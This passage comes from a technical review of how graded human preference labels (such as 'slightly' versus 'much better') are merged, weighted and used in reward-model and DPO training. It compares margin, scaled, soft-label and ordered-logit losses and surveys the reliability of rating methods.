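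Averaging also assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. If "slightly better", "better" and "much better" count as 1, 2 and 3, then two grades of "slightly better" and one of "much better" average 1.67, which rounds to "better", the same result as three grades of "better". The merged grade is too low if the difference meant by "much better" is far more than three times the difference meant by "slightly better".

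Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw grades, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after they removed the zeros. They take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but keeping the three most similar grades and dropping the pairs that still disagree will raise kappa even if the raters are no more reliable. The raw figure is a better guide to how well one more rater would agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref without such filtering.

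The merging rule matters even more with fewer raters. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the majority view of MultiPref's two experts with that of its two crowdworkers. The experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, which left no majority, so the result depended on the merging rule. When a split counted as a tie, the experts and the crowdworkers favored opposite responses on 2.5% of pairs. With the same ratings, when a split went to response A if either rater had chosen it and otherwise to B, the figure was 29.8%.

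### Which pairs do developers throw away?

Most of these developers discard the weakest preferences. Anthropic dropped its lowest grade, Meta kept only the stronger preferences for Llama 3, and Nvidia left out pairs whose merged rating was zero, saying they may add noise. Kaufmann and colleagues randomly picked one of the four MultiPref ratings for each pair to imitate an ordinary dataset, and they ignored ties.

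Dropping weak preferences makes sense if they are mostly guesses. But it also leaves the reward model with the pairs that are easiest to tell apart, and it may learn less from those. To keep its extra generated training pairs from being too easy for the reward model, *Nemotron-Cascade* paired deliberately bad responses from a stronger language model with good responses from a weaker one. In OpenAI's summarization work, dropping low-confidence labels made the reward model worse.

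Nvidia left response pairs with a merged rating of zero out of its own training but included them in the public HelpSteer3-Preference data, so outside researchers can test whether excluding them was a good choice.

### Do the grades predict which response wins?

If raters chose grades at random, a reward model would predict their choices equally well at every grade. Meta's researchers tested this on pairs held out from each weekly batch. The table shows how often a reward model gave the higher score to the response the rater chose. The second column is for a version trained only on which response won.

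| Rater's grade | Helpfulness, trained with grades | Helpfulness, trained without grades | Safety, trained with grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 79.1% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 66.9% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 59.8% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 54.5% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Accuracy falls at every step down the scale, for both kinds of data. The column for the model trained without grades is the most informative, because that model could not have learned what raters mean by "significantly better", yet it agreed with them far more often on pairs they had given that grade. The grades must therefore be related to something in the responses, and a dataset that stores only the winner loses that information.

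The bottom row also implies that more than half of the test pairs had one of the two weakest grades. The safety model was right on at least 76.3% of pairs at each of the two stronger grades, but on only 64.5% overall. Even if it was right on only 55.3% of the other pairs, those pairs would have to be a majority to bring the overall accuracy down that far.

An accuracy of 54.7% on "negligibly better/unsure" pairs is only slightly above chance, but it suggests that at least some of those choices were predictable from the text, as Peirce and Jastrow's experiment with finger pressures would suggest. Some of that predictability could come from habits such as favoring longer answers, so it doesn't prove that raters detected a real difference in quality.

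In later work, Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the majority labels in MultiPref and compared its predictions on clear preferences and ties. When no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning. When most raters had declared a tie, the average was 66%. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a larger reward model trained on other data, the averages were 84% and 76%. Both models gave lower probabilities for ties, but a model that matched the raters would have given probabilities close to 50%.

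HelpSteer2-Preference offers another check, because its raters also scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The difference between the two responses' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the merged grade. Slight preferences usually went with a difference of one point, and strong ones with three or four. This is weaker evidence than Meta's, since the same raters gave the scores and the preferences one after the other and had reason to make them consistent. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the merged grade still favored one of them in 45.5% of cases, because the comparison picked up differences that a five-point score was too coarse to show.

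### Are the grades evenly spaced?

Nvidia's numbers, 1, 2 and 3, are a convenient assumption about what the words mean, which Meta's accuracy figures can roughly test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the higher-reward response 79.1% of the time when the rewards differ by 1.33. An accuracy of 79.1% therefore corresponds to a difference of about 1.33 if the reward model always ranks the responses correctly. It doesn't, so the true differences are probably larger, but the pattern is still useful.

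| Rater's grade | Helpfulness, trained without grades | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Slightly better | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Better | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| Significantly better | 1.33 | 2.81 |

For helpfulness, the three upper grades are in a ratio of about 1 to 1.8 to 3.4, close to Nvidia's numbers. For safety, the ratio is 1 to 1.8 to 4.3, and "significantly better" corresponds to a difference twice as large as it does for helpfulness. The reward models may be better at recognizing unsafe responses than unhelpful ones, which could explain part of this. Still, these figures don't support assigning the same number to "significantly better" in both datasets.

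A more serious problem is that these differences are still measured in units of the noise in raters' choices, so a large difference may only mean that the choice was easy to predict. In Meta's safety data, 18% of pairs had one safe and one unsafe response, with the safe one chosen. The safety model was right on 94% of those pairs, but on only 57% of pairs where both responses were safe and 60% where both were unsafe. Much of its success on "significantly better" pairs may come from the conspicuous contrast between safe and unsafe responses.

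Meta's researchers also report that raters agreed more on such pairs, where the responses were more distinct. High accuracy, high agreement and strong grades therefore tend to occur together, and any of the three could be a sign that the better response was easy to identify. But a strong grade from one rater doesn't guarantee that another will agree. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

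It remains unsettled whether raters grade by how important a difference is or by how obvious the choice is. Nearly everyone would want both the typo and the dangerous medical advice corrected. If raters grade by importance, they will call the corrected typo "slightly better" and the corrected advice "significantly better", and the grade will supply what the binary label lacks. If they grade by obviousness, they will give both corrections the top grade, which will add little to what many binary votes could show. The steep fall in Meta's accuracy figures is consistent with grading by obviousness, but also with grading by importance if important differences in ordinary data are usually easy to spot.

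A developer could test whether raters are grading how much better one response is or how easy the choice was by adding test pairs to the rating queue. Some pairs would contain an obvious but trivial flaw, such as a misspelled word, and others a serious flaw that takes effort to find, such as a wrong dose in a long answer. Raters who found the wrong dose but still gave that pair a weaker grade than the misspelling pair would be reporting how easy the choice was, regardless of the form's wording.

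## How are graded labels used in training, and do they help?

The standard Bradley-Terry loss doesn't take a grade as input, so a developer who wants to train on "slightly better" and "significantly better" has to change the formula. Researchers have tried several changes, based on different ideas of what a grade means. The measured gains over binary labels are mostly small, and the larger ones come from single training runs or from methods that change other things as well.

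### Margins, weights and soft labels

Let Δ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Meta's researchers gave the Llama 2 reward models a margin, m:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Afsharrad and colleagues report a test that used a margin of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". When the label is "significantly better", the chosen response must score 3 points higher than the rejected one to get the same loss that equal scores would give under the ordinary formula.

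Nvidia's Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm:

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ)

Here m is 3 for "much better", 2 for the middle grade on their form and 1 for "slightly better". As they point out, this is like showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times as often as a "slightly better" one.

Apple's researchers instead turned grades into soft labels in 2024. A soft label p is a training target between 0 and 1 in place of a definite winner:

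soft-label loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

The values of p might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 from the strongest grade to the weakest.

The push a label gives to Δ is the negative slope of the loss. It equals σ(m − Δ) for the margin loss, m × σ(−Δ) for the scaled loss and p − σ(Δ) for the soft-label loss. The table compares them at Δ = 1, where the reward model already gives the chosen response a 73% chance of winning. A positive push widens the gap between the scores, as in the table for ties.

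| Grade | Binary label | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly (or much) better | +0.269 | +0.881 | +0.807 | +0.219 |
| Better | +0.269 | +0.731 | +0.538 | +0.119 |
| Slightly better | +0.269 | +0.500 | +0.269 | +0.019 |
| Negligibly better | +0.269 | +0.269 | — | −0.081 |

For pairs with the weakest grade, a margin and a soft label can move the reward gap in opposite directions. When the model gives the preferred response a 73% chance of winning, a margin of 0 leaves the ordinary loss, which widens the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.269. A soft label of 0.65 narrows the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.081, because the model's prediction is higher than the label. The margin suits a grade that measures how much better a response is, since the rater does prefer the response but it need not win by any particular amount, whereas the soft label suits a grade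 that expresses doubt, where the rater's choice has about a one in three chance of being wrong.

However, the margin loss only partly captures the size of a preference, because it sets a minimum gap but no maximum. If raters keep calling a corrected typo "negligibly better", training with a margin of 0 keeps widening the gap, just as it would with binary labels. The soft label stops the widening at Δ = 0.62, where the predicted chance of winning reaches 65%. That percentage wrongly implies doubt about whether the corrected version is better, but a developer who cares about size would want the small gap.

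With margins, score differences also no longer match how often raters choose each response. Suppose 80% of raters call A slightly better and 20% call B slightly better. The ordinary loss fits a score difference of 1.39, which converts back to an 80% chance of choosing A. A margin of 1 on every label raises the difference to 2.15, which converts to 90%.

The scaled loss keeps the original difference in this example because both sides have the same weight. If the 20% had called B "much better", their votes would count three times and the difference would fall to 0.29. Graded labels therefore make it possible to weigh a strong minority against a weak majority, which binary labels don't allow, but the grades don't establish that three is the right weight.

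A loss can also use a soft label without ever reversing the push. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lists a variant called GAPO, whose loss is −log σ((2p − 1)Δ). With p = 0.65 and Δ = 1, the push is +0.13, about half the push from a binary label.

### Learning the thresholds from the data

All these numbers are the developer's guesses. A statistical method called ordered logit can estimate them instead. McCullagh set it out in 1980 for ordered categories in general, and Agresti applied it to paired comparisons in 1992. Afsharrad and colleagues use it to train reward models.

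The derivation starts from the threshold model used earlier to measure information. If a rater gives a certain grade when the judgment falls between a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b, the probability of that grade is

σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores.

For the top grade, b is infinite and the first term is 1. With a single threshold at zero, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, and with two thresholds it becomes Rao and Kupper's model of ties.

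Because the slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), the push on Δ simplifies to

σ(a − Δ) − σ(Δ − b)

This is the probability of a judgment below the grade's range minus the probability of one above it. Training on the label therefore raises Δ when the model assigns more probability below the range than above it, and lowers Δ when it assigns more above.

Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same numbers as Meta's margins. At Δ = 1, the ordered logit pushes on Δ, from the weakest grade to the strongest, are −0.23, +0.23, +0.61 and +0.88. For the top grade, the ordered logit and margin loss formulas are identical. They differ for the other grades because the margin loss has no upper threshold, so it treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". With ordered logit, repeated grades of "slightly better" stop moving Δ once it reaches 1.5, the middle of that grade's range.

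The method also removes the conflict between size and doubt, but only by assuming that every pair has the same noise. Under that assumption, raters often get small differences in quality wrong, so a weak grade is evidence of both a small difference and doubt. The typo is still an exception. Learned thresholds also don't correct for raters on different projects using the same words differently, unless the developer fits separate thresholds for each project.

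Afsharrad and colleagues adapt the method to Nvidia's merged grades, which run from −3 to 3 and include 0. In their most successful version, the thresholds for the two responses mirror each other, so swapping the order makes no difference. If every training pair already falls within the correct range, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss by making the noise relatively smaller, so the scores and thresholds can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large thresholds, which also fixes the scale of the scores.

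### Does ordered logit beat the simpler losses?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 separately. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, where a reward model must score the better of two responses higher, and on RM-Bench, a similar test. The averages in the table are over the six combinations of language model and dataset. The all-threshold loss treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question.

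| Loss | RewardBench average | Settings won | RM-Bench average | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, mirrored thresholds | 78.5% | 3 | 63.8% | 4 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 2 | 62.0% | 0 |
| Margin | 75.4% | 0 | 62.8% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 0 | 60.7% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, free thresholds | 75.1% | 0 | 60.1% | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 1 | 59.9% | 0 |

Ordered logit with mirrored thresholds has the best averages, but it leads by only one or two points, and each result comes from one training run. The version with free thresholds learns only three more numbers and could reproduce the mirrored solution, yet it scored more than three points lower on both tests. Overfitting three numbers is unlikely to explain such a drop, so unstable training or chance probably contributed, and either could also produce a lead of one or two points.

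A robustness test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers randomly moved every training grade up or down one level, the Llama reward model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for the original grades. When they moved only three quarters of the grades, it scored 80.8%. They conclude that learned thresholds compensate for this kind of error. Another possible explanation is that the exact grade matters little for picking the better response, since a one-level move can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

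More basically, the table leaves out ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so it compares ways of using grades but doesn't show whether grades help. An appendix includes one comparison with ordinary training, using Llama and HelpSteer2. The Bradley-Terry reward model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the ordered-logit model made 282, or 35% fewer.

That is a large improvement, but it comes from a single run of each method. Some of it may be due to extra data. HelpSteer2's training set includes 1,911 pairs with a merged grade of 0, which ordered logit can use but the ordinary loss cannot, since they have no winner. The error count is also hard to reconcile with the main results. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so 282 errors imply an accuracy of about 91%, but the same method averaged 84.3% on the same data. That average weights four categories of different sizes equally, which may not explain the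 whole difference.

The same appendix reports that when the models ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 3.83 for the ordinary model and 0.50 for ordered logit, a reduction of 87%. But the two models' scores may be on different scales, because the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordered-logit scores small and the ordinary model has no similar constraint. Dividing all the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would make the two averages equal without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would first divide each model's errors by its typical score difference.

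If the grades carry usable information, a model trained on them should also be able to predict the grade of a new pair. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordered-logit model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Based on the distribution of merged grades in HelpSteer2-Preference, always answering "no overall preference" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time, so the model has learned a modest amount about strength.

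Afsharrad and colleagues also added thresholds to reward models they had already trained with the other losses. The best of these was exactly right on 16.1% of pairs and within one level on 48.7%, which is worse than always giving the same answer. They take this as evidence that the scores and thresholds must be learned together. However, they fitted the thresholds on pairs that the reward models had already trained on for five epochs, where score differences can be very different from those on new pairs. Fitting the thresholds on new pairs would be a better test.

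### Nvidia's comparison

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of binary and graded training, using HelpSteer2-Preference to train a much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They also used the raters' separate helpfulness scores to compare the binary and graded losses with regression, which trains a model to predict each response's score directly. They then repeated the pairwise training, starting from the regression model.

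| Training | RewardBench, from the original model | RewardBench, from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% | — |

The scaled loss improved on binary training by about one point from either starting point, while the margin loss added little or nothing. Starting from the original model, scaling raised accuracy on difficult chat questions from 80.3 to 83.5% but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9 to 96.0%. For each method, the researchers reported results from the learning rate and saved version of the model that did best on RewardBench itself. This doesn't favor any one method, but it makes a one-point difference less trustworthy.

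Meta's gain from margins on helpfulness, shown earlier, was similarly small, at 0.7 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that scaling may work better than a margin because a margin can give a high loss to pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly, which could lead the model away from a correct prediction. For example, if raters call a response "much better" and the model scores it only 1 point higher than the other, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. But the gradient from that pair always acts to widen the correct gap, so any harm must come from its effect on other pairs, through the parameters they share.

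They also suggest that raters make more mistakes on slight preferences, so giving those pairs less weight gives cleaner labels more influence. If so, the scaled loss works because the grades reflect how uncertain the labels are, even though its weights seem to represent how strong the preferences are. A better score for the scaled loss therefore doesn't show whether the grades measure strength or uncertainty.

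To test whether strong grades are more reliable, Khorasani and colleagues set aside one rater's answer for each pair in part of HelpSteer3. When the remaining raters agreed on a winner and their average grade was at most 1.5, the rater whose answer was set aside chose the same winner 96.4% of the time. When the average was higher, that rater agreed in all 3,929 cases.

This perfect agreement probably comes from how Nvidia filters its data. Under the rule described for HelpSteer2-Preference, the three grades kept for a pair can disagree about the winner only if all three are "slightly better", which puts every disagreement in the lowest group. The published counts for HelpSteer3 fit this pattern exactly. The test therefore can't show how often strong grades are wrong before filtering.

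Some kinds of extra detail did not help in Nvidia's experiments. A model that learned to write out the rater's reasons before naming the better response scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one that learned only to name the response scored 90.0%. Adding back the pairs that the filter had removed because raters disagreed too much lowered the best scaled model's score from 93.7% to 92.7%.

The advantage of scaling nearly vanished when Wang and colleagues used the grades in DPO:

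| DPO version | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Scaled | 41.0% | 52.9% |

Both are automatic tests in which a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. The differences are well within the margin of error, which is nearly three points either way on Arena Hard. The researchers reached 85.0% on that test by training with reinforcement learning on their best reward model's scores, so the training method mattered far more than using grades in DPO.

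### Noise and step size in DPO

In DPO, the factor β in the reward difference further complicates comparisons. Following the usual derivation, Kruzhilov writes β as the penalty for drift divided by the raters' noise scale, so noisier raters mean a lower β. But β also multiplies every update, so lowering it slows training.

Kruzhilov showed the effect by training a 4-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 at several values of β and a fixed learning rate. Lowering β should let the model drift further from its starting point, and the drift did rise from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002. At 0.0005, however, the model hardly moved because the updates had become too small. These runs used plain gradient descent, and the adaptive optimizers that most developers use can partly hide the problem.

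A method that changes a pair's weight or noise scale can change the result just by changing how much that pair influences training. This matters for the most ambitious attempt to use graded labels in DPO.

### A noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues combine margins with an estimate of how noisy each prompt is. Their loss is

−log σ((Δ − m) / q)

where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade, and q is the prompt's noise scale. Their theorem on when margins can identify q has almost no application to real datasets, as noted earlier, so they estimate it by pooling information across prompts:

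1. They split the prompts into five groups and train five temporary models with ordinary margins, each on four of the groups.
2. They calculate the reward difference for every pair with the temporary model that did not train on its prompt.
3. They train a small network to predict q from the text of the prompt. Where the chosen response's lead falls short of the margin, the fit favors a larger q, and where the lead exceeds the margin, it favors a smaller one. The network must keep q between 0.5 and 2.
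4. They fix these values of q and train the final model.

The full method also divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length, because the ratio sums contributions from every word and a long response has more of them.

They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3 and compared their answers with those of an ordinary DPO model on 800 new prompts. Another reward model, Skywork, judged the answers. A score of 50% means no improvement over DPO.

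| Method | Uses grades | Wins against DPO, 1B | Wins against DPO, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with fixed margins | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO, with smaller margins | Yes | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| MMPO, with soft labels | Yes | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| SimPO | No | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Margins and learned q | Yes | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Margins and length division, q = 1 | Yes | — | 56.6% |
| Full method | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |

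Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which reflects the choice of prompts but not variation between training runs. Fixed margins made no detectable difference to the small model and helped the larger one slightly. The larger model did worse with soft labels, which were close to 1 for every grade, than with DPO. It did better with SimPO than with fixed margins, although SimPO ignores grades and uses the same margin for every pair. SimPO also divides each response's log-probability by its length.

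The full method did much better, winning 65.3% of comparisons with the larger model. With q fixed at 1, it won only 56.6%, and the version with the learned q won 57.7% of direct comparisons between the two. Both versions used margins, so this part of the improvement can't come from the margins alone. The grades may still have contributed indirectly, because the researchers used them to estimate q.

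It's also unclear whether q measures noise. When the reward difference equals the margin, a pair with q = 0.5 affects the update four times as strongly as one with q = 2, so the method gives some prompts more weight than others. This weighting could help even if q tracks difficulty or errors in the temporary models, and Khorasani and colleagues say q may reflect these too.

An earlier version of the method used a network trained to predict how much raters' grades for a pair varied, and set q from those predictions. On prompts outside the training data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.015 with the actual variation, so they were practically useless as a measure of disagreement. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model still won 54.4% of its comparisons with DPO, close to the 55.9% for the later version without length division.

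A second judge, GPT-4.1, supports the main result. It compared the 8-billion-parameter models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval. The full method won 21.6% of these comparisons, the version with q = 1 won 17.8%, DPO won 16.4% and SimPO won 15.3%. SimPO had ranked second with the first judge but came last with this one, so some of the differences between methods depend heavily on the judge. The full method's advantage over SimPO also almost disappeared on HelpSteer2, where the small models won 64.7% of 224 comparisons with DPO when trained with the full method and 63.0% when trained with SimPO.

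### Numerical ratings in DPO

A developer who has a rating for each response can use the difference between the ratings, g, in place of a grade. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive two ways to do this. The first, RDPO, has the loss

−log σ(Δ − wg)

where w is the weight given to the ratings. It looks like a margin loss, but the reasoning behind it is different. The goal is a model that maximizes the sum of two rewards, one learned from the choices and one equal to w times the rating. The Δ of the trained model contains both, so the loss subtracts the part that comes from the ratings before comparing the rest with the rater's choice. If the chosen response has the lower rating, g is negative, which a grade's margin never is.

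The derivation also implies that if the ratings are perfectly accurate and w is 1, as in the main experiments, the model learns reward differences twice as large as the true ones. A developer could get the same effect without ratings by halving the penalty for drift. A model trained with margins may therefore differ from an ordinary DPO model partly because it moves further from its starting point.

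Their second method, ML-RDPO, avoids this doubling by treating the rating difference as a noisy measurement of Δ:

−log σ(Δ) + (g − Δ)² / (2V)

V is the assumed variance of the error in the ratings. The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second pulls Δ toward g, more strongly when V is small. If a pair has no ratings, the developer can leave out the second term. In one experiment, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

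The theory gives a good reason to want such ratings. For methods that learn only from choices, the number of labels needed for the known guarantees grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. With accurate ratings, it grows only polynomially. This matches the earlier calculation, where a binary label carried a hundred times less information about a difference of 6 than about a difference of 0. A rating of the size of the difference doesn't become less informative in this way as the difference grows.

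Viano and colleagues also prove that RDPO's guarantee is no worse than DPO's when the ratings are poor, if w is set correctly, which requires knowing how inaccurate the ratings are. To test what happens when a developer misjudges this, they swapped the two responses' ratings in up to 30% of the training pairs. The results hardly changed with w = 1 but got worse quickly with w = 4.

The main experiments trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and ML-RDPO in two. Both usually did better than methods that used only choices or only ratings. The ratings came from GPT-4, so the experiments show that a strong model's ratings can improve DPO, but not whether human ratings are accurate enough to do the same.

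### Margins that come from a model

Ratings from a model are cheap and consistent, and several other methods depend on them. RPO trains a language model so that its predicted chance of choosing each response matches the chance implied by a set of ratings. In Viano and colleagues' experiments, RPO performed best on the remaining test but did worse on the others, and the researchers found it hard to tune. Distilled DPO ignores the binary choices and trains the model so that its reward differences match the rating differences.

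These methods can add information when the ratings come from a source with information that the training labels lack. γ-PO has no such source, because it sets each pair's margin from the current scores of the model being trained. Those scores depend on the same binary labels, so the margins can change which pairs training emphasizes but can't show how strongly a rater felt. In Khorasani and colleagues' tests on 800 prompts, γ-PO won 54.6% of comparisons with DPO for the small model and 49.8% for the larger one.

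## Can people state the strength of a preference reliably?

Training on grades, ratings or prices helps only if people would give similar answers on another day. People repeat the direction of a strong preference fairly often and an exact number much less often, but how often they repeat either depends partly on the question. Psychologists have tested the main kinds of question far more thoroughly on words, faces and opinions than anyone has on AI responses.

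### Six ways of asking

| Method | What the rater does | What the answers provide |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rating | Scores each response alone, for example from 1 to 7 | Ordered categories; equal steps are an assumption |
| Graded comparison | Picks a response and grades the difference | Ordered categories of difference |
| Slider | Marks a point on a line between two extremes | A number between fixed limits; equal distances are an assumption |
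| Magnitude estimation | Gives numbers in proportion, so something twice as strong gets twice the number | Ratios, if the rater can judge them |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and the worst of several responses | A score relative to the other responses in the set |
| Willingness to pay | Names the most he or she would pay for the better response | An amount of money with no upper limit |

The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed magnitude estimation in the 1950s to measure sensations such as brightness and loudness by asking people for numbers proportional to what they perceived. Such ratios only make sense on a scale with a true zero. Brightness is zero in darkness, but an answer's quality has no obvious zero. The difference in quality between two answers is zero when they are equally good, so a rater can meaningfully say that correcting a wrong dose matters a thousand times as much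 as correcting a typo.

In best-worst scaling, people pick the best and worst items from a set. With four items, one answer settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. An item's score is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. If a person never made a mistake, these scores would depend only on the order of the items and on which sets they appeared in. The method therefore shares a weakness with binary labels, because it measures strength mainly through inconsistency. As with binary choices, comparing corrections to different answers would reveal more about trade-offs.

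### Ratings and best-worst choices head to head

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, measured how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases sound. Online workers rated each term from −4 to 4, and also picked the most positive and most negative terms from sets of four, a method called best-worst scaling. With the same number of answers for each method, the rankings from two random halves of the answers had a correlation of 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many answers to reach 0.95.

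However, a worker reads four terms to give one best-worst answer. Each term appeared in 80 best-worst answers but received only 20 ratings. To reach a correlation of 0.95, workers had to read each term about 12 times with best-worst scaling and 10 times with the rating scale, so the two methods were about equally reliable for the same amount of reading.

The Spearman-Brown formula makes the same point. If reliability is R, collecting k times as many independent judgments should raise it to

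kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Four times as many ratings would raise their reliability from 0.95 to 0.99, which is enough to explain the overall difference. It doesn't explain the difference for positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong". Reliability for these phrases was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings, and quadrupling the ratings would raise 0.17 only to about 0.45. Best-worst scaling would probably save less time on long AI responses, because they take much longer to read than single words, but it could still help with responses that are hard to rate on their own.

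*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton et al., 2019) tested whether people give the same answers several days later. In one study, 332 people judged how distinctive 30 faces were. Half rated each face from 1 to 9, and half used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least distinctive of five faces at a time. The correlation between a person's scores in the two sessions averaged 0.53 for ratings and 0.66 for best-worst scaling. In another study, on trustworthiness, the averages were 0.63 and 0.76. Repetition may explain part of the advantage, because people using best-worst scaling saw each face in five or six sets per session, while raters scored it only once.

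The choice of method matters less when scores are averaged over many people. With eight people judging distinctiveness, the estimated reliability of the average score was 0.66 for ratings and 0.70 for best-worst scaling. With 50 people, it was 0.93 and 0.95. Preference datasets usually have one to five raters per pair, so the choice of method matters more for them.

Ratings are sometimes more reliable than choices. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, compared several ways of asking how natural a sentence sounds and found ratings especially repeatable. In personality testing, *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* reports that binary choices between two statements were somewhat less reliable than graded answers, probably because each choice carries less information. *CurmElo* describes earlier comparisons in which forced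 choices were less biased than rating scales but also less reliable.

### Do raters repeat their comparisons?

The most direct recent test on AI responses, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), was small. People compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

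| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Both grades | 51 of 75 (68%) |

A change to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so not all of the 41% of slight preferences that failed to repeat were reversals. With so few pairs, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two grades about one time in six. Still, the gap fits the pattern in Meta's data, where raters' choices were easier to predict when they gave stronger grades. The researchers who ran the repeat test responded to their result by keeping only the "much better" pairs for training and testing their reward model. They checked whether people preferred the same side again, not whether people gave the same grade, so the test did not measure how repeatable the grades are.

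People often give a different score when they rate the same item again. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate 180 terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The rating changed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points, and it changed more often after longer gaps. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5 and later rescored some pairs with the order reversed. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases.

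### Response styles and context

Some raters favor the extremes of a scale and others favor the middle, a habit psychologists call a response style. Suppose two raters agree that one improvement is small, a second is moderate and a third is large. One scores them 1, 5 and 9, and the other scores them 4, 5 and 6. The gap between the small and large improvements is 8 points for the first rater and 2 for the second, so the first has four times as much influence on their combined scores.

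*Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites an estimate that such habits account for up to 25% of the variation in scores. Having people choose between items removes some of these habits. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* points out that a person who has to rank items can't endorse them all. Graded comparisons bring back part of the problem, because a rater can call every difference "much better".

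Scores also depend on what else a person has seen or imagined. Burton and colleagues note that one person may give the top score to the most attractive face in a set, while another may reserve it for an even more attractive face that they imagine. In the distinctiveness study, they showed everyone in the rating group all 30 faces for 0.3 seconds each before the ratings began. A developer could similarly show raters examples of trivial, moderate and serious differences before they start grading.

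### Does a finer scale measure more?

One objection to detailed scales is that people can't tell a 63 from a 66, so the extra digits only record noise. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* describes a review by Cox, who argued that more options can carry more information but add random error if people can't use them properly. Cox advised against offering two or three options, or more than nine, and concluded that no single number suits every purpose. Older experiments also conflict. According to *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, one study found the highest reliability with nine points, while another found it with five and lower reliability with ten or more.

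A coarse scale adds rounding error to a rater's judgments, so noise alone doesn't make a fine scale worse. If true values are spread evenly and the steps have width w, rounding adds w²/12 to the variance of a judgment. This increases the variance by 75% when the steps are three times as wide as the standard deviation of the rater's noise, but by only 8% when they are one standard deviation wide. Finer steps should therefore help a lot at first and very little once they are smaller than the rater's noise, provided they don't make the task harder.

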